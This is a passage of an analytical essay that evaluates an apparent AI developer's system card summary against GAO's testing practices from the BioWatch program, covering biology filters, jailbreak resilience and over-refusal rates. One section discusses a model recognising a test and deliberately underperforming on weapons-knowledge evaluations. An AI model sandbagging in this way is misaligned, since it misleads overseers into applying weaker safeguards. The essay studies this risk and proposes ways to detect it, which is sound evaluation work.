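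The fourth practice gets the same score. The summary omits the number of conversations behind the biology result and any range of uncertainty. Anthropic does calculate margins of error for at least some of its tests, since it reports that a small drop on election questions was within the margin of error.

Anthropic partly demonstrates the fifth practice by using a standard set of evaluations from one model to the next, which allows it to detect a decline. For example, it found that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. But on biological weapons the summary reports an improvement without giving its size, so readers can't tell whether the failure rate fell from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 35%. Anthropic also reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", but this is an average over all subjects and reveals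 little about the false alarms biologists meet.

### Hard conditions and changing filters

Testing longer conversations is a form of resilience testing, because a person can spread a dangerous request over several messages, so there is partial evidence of the sixth practice. Anthropic goes further in the summary's paragraph on hacking. It reports that it has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk or trick a model past its safeguards, and that it has found no evidence of one of critical severity. These statements apply only to cybersecurity. The paragraph on chemical and biological risks includes no similar statements, and a hurried reader could easily assume the reassurance covers those risks too.

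The seventh practice concerns requirements. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on an updated threshold for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The experts recommended revising thresholds as tests reveal more about models. A company should also publish the old and new wording and the result that prompted the change, for the same reason that DHS should have explained Gen-3's relaxed sensitivity better.

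A threshold of this kind describes how dangerous a model has to be before Anthropic treats it differently. Anthropic could refine the threshold for years without ever stating how well the safeguards must then work, so it is only partial evidence of the practice.

Anthropic has also partly shown the eighth practice. Its filters have handled real traffic since June, and it changed them when they blocked too many harmless requests. This gives it an advantage over Gen-3's builders, who never saw their system in daily use. It is not known how much the change reduced protection.

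The 85% drop in blocked requests doesn't show whether the filter still catches dangerous ones, and the tenfold drop in alarms at one port had the same limitation. Suppose the old filter blocked 10,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. If Anthropic removed only false alarms, the new filter still blocks all 20 dangerous requests. If the cut fell evenly on harmless and dangerous requests, it blocks three. The drop is 85% in both cases, but Anthropic could tell them apart by running the same set of dangerous requests through the old and new filters.

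| Practice | Anthropic reports | Outsiders report | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Stronger biological safeguards than on Sonnet 5.5 | A blogger questioned how Anthropic matches safeguards to models | Who accepts the remaining risk, and by what rule | Partly shown |
| 2. Users | A verification program for researchers | The filter on Fable 5 blocked too many harmless requests | Any role for researchers in design or testing | Not shown |
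| 3. System boundaries | Agent tests ran without production safeguards | Nothing on this point | Whether the filters were on in the biology tests | Not shown |
| 4. Statistical design | A margin of error for election questions | Nothing on this point | Numbers of tests and ranges for biology | Not shown |
| 5. Measurement | Better results than Opus 5 in biology conversations | Nothing on this point | The failure rates themselves | Partly shown |
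| 6. Resilience | Tests with longer conversations | Nothing on this point | Results of attempts to defeat the biological safeguards | Partly shown |
| 7. Requirements | An updated threshold for new weapons | Nothing on this point | A required level of protection | Partly shown |
| 8. Improvement | The same safeguards carried over to a new model | An 85% cut in blocks on Fable 5 | Protection before and after the change | Partly shown |

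### Practices that need changing for AI

The third, fourth and fifth practices apply to the filter almost unchanged. AI developers can follow them more cheaply than DHS could, because they can run the same requests with the filter on and off and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

The sixth item also applies to the filter, but the experts had in mind dust, salt spray and diesel exhaust, which don't adapt to the detector. Someone trying to defeat a filter can learn from each failure, so testers need people who choose their next attempt after seeing the last one fail.

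User involvement needs more thought, because the users of an AI model include the few people its safeguards are meant to stop. DHS could safely have shown Gen-3 to every health official in the country, but a developer that consulted all its users about what the filter blocks would also be informing attackers. Two smaller groups could take the place of GAO's user community. One is researchers whose identity and work Anthropic has already checked through its verification program. They know which harmless questions look dangerous, and could also point out dangerous questions that look harmless. The other is the Anthropic staff who read the alerts, the closest equivalent of the city official who receives a BioWatch alarm. They would know whether they can handle the volume of alerts.

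Continuous improvement has to be much faster for an AI safeguard than it was for Gen-3. DHS spent 13 months on the first phase of Gen-3 tests. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 less than four months after Fable 5, and loosened Fable 5's biology filter in between. By the time a 13-month test ended, customers would have stopped using the product it tested.

GAO's experts warned that after any design change, testers must recheck everything that worked before, in case the change broke it. If each change independently has a 5% chance of breaking some part of a safeguard, the chance that at least one of ten changes will is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Putting a new model behind an old filter counts as a change, because the new model may word its answers in ways the filter has not handled before. After each change, a developer can rerun a fixed collection of past attacks overnight. This shows only whether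 something has broken since the last version, so the developer can also bring in people with new attacks every few months.

### What the list leaves out

A portal monitor has no way to detect that a truck belongs to a test team, so the experts had no reason to include a practice for detectors that behave differently under test. An AI model may recognize a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this among the limits of its assessment of whether models might pursue harmful aims of their own: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

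A model that recognises a test might refuse dangerous questions more often than usual. It might also perform below its ability when tested on what it knows about weapons. That second behaviour would lead the developer to place the model at too low a level and give it safeguards that are too weak. Nothing in the summary suggests that Opus 5.5 did either, but the case for keeping it below CB-2 rests partly on certain weaknesses it showed, which support the case only if they are real. This is less of a problem for a separate filter, because a program that only sorts text has little opportunity to act differently in a test.

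A ninth practice could require testers to measure how much a system's behaviour depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators could apply this to Opus 5.5's CB-2 tests by offering the model a strong incentive to do well, or training it briefly on similar problems, and seeing whether the weaknesses disappear.

The list also doesn't require independent testing. GAO discusses independent advisers and test agents in its commentary on the practices, but a developer could follow all eight without involving anyone outside the company. This mattered less for Gen-3, because military laboratories did much of the testing, but it would leave an AI developer to evaluate its own safeguard.

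The most serious omission became clear only later, when GAO closed two of its 2015 recommendations on BioWatch, one as implemented and the other as not implemented. The implemented one was to use the eight practices. DHS had moved some testing to an earlier stage of its purchases, and in 2018 it cancelled a set of enhancements to BioWatch after comparing the alternatives and running a test with simulants from air collection to final result. The other recommendation called for performance requirements and an assessment of Gen-2 against them.

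DHS therefore satisfied the auditors about how it would test future equipment without ever establishing what the current equipment must detect. An AI developer could likewise involve users, report confidence intervals and retest after every change, earning full scores on most of the checklist, even if no result would require it to act. The seventh practice, refining requirements, comes closest to preventing this, but it applies only once a requirement has been written.

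### Three disclosures that would raise the scores

Three additions to the summary would raise most of the scores, and none would require Anthropic to publish its test questions or describe how anyone got past the filter.

The first is a single row of results for an attack on the complete biological safeguard, next to a limit fixed before the test. With invented figures, it could look like this:

| What was on | Testers | Effort | Obtained a usable answer | 95% range | Limit set in advance |
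|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, filters and account checks | 40 trained biologists | 20 hours each | 3 (7.5%) | 2% to 20% | 10% |

This row would raise five of the eight scores, those for system boundaries, statistical design, measurement, resilience and requirements. It would also keep Anthropic from overstating what it had learned. Three successes in 40 is below the limit, but the range extends to twice the limit, so the test would not show that the safeguard met the limit.

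The second is a record of changes. Anthropic would report what share of dangerous requests and what share of biologists' harmless requests the filter blocked before and after each change to it and each new model behind it. This record would have answered the main question about the August loosening, and would raise the score for continuous improvement.

The third is a short statement of who took part. It would name the outside organisations that tested the biological safeguards rather than the model's general abilities, describe what researchers and alert reviewers contributed before release, and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. This would raise the scores for accountability and user involvement.

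Some of this may already be in the card's detailed chapters. If so, Anthropic only needs to copy it into the summary. If no biologist helped design or test the filter, Anthropic should publish that too. The score for user involvement would then change from "not shown" to "not done", and the company would know that it needed to change its testing as well as its reporting.
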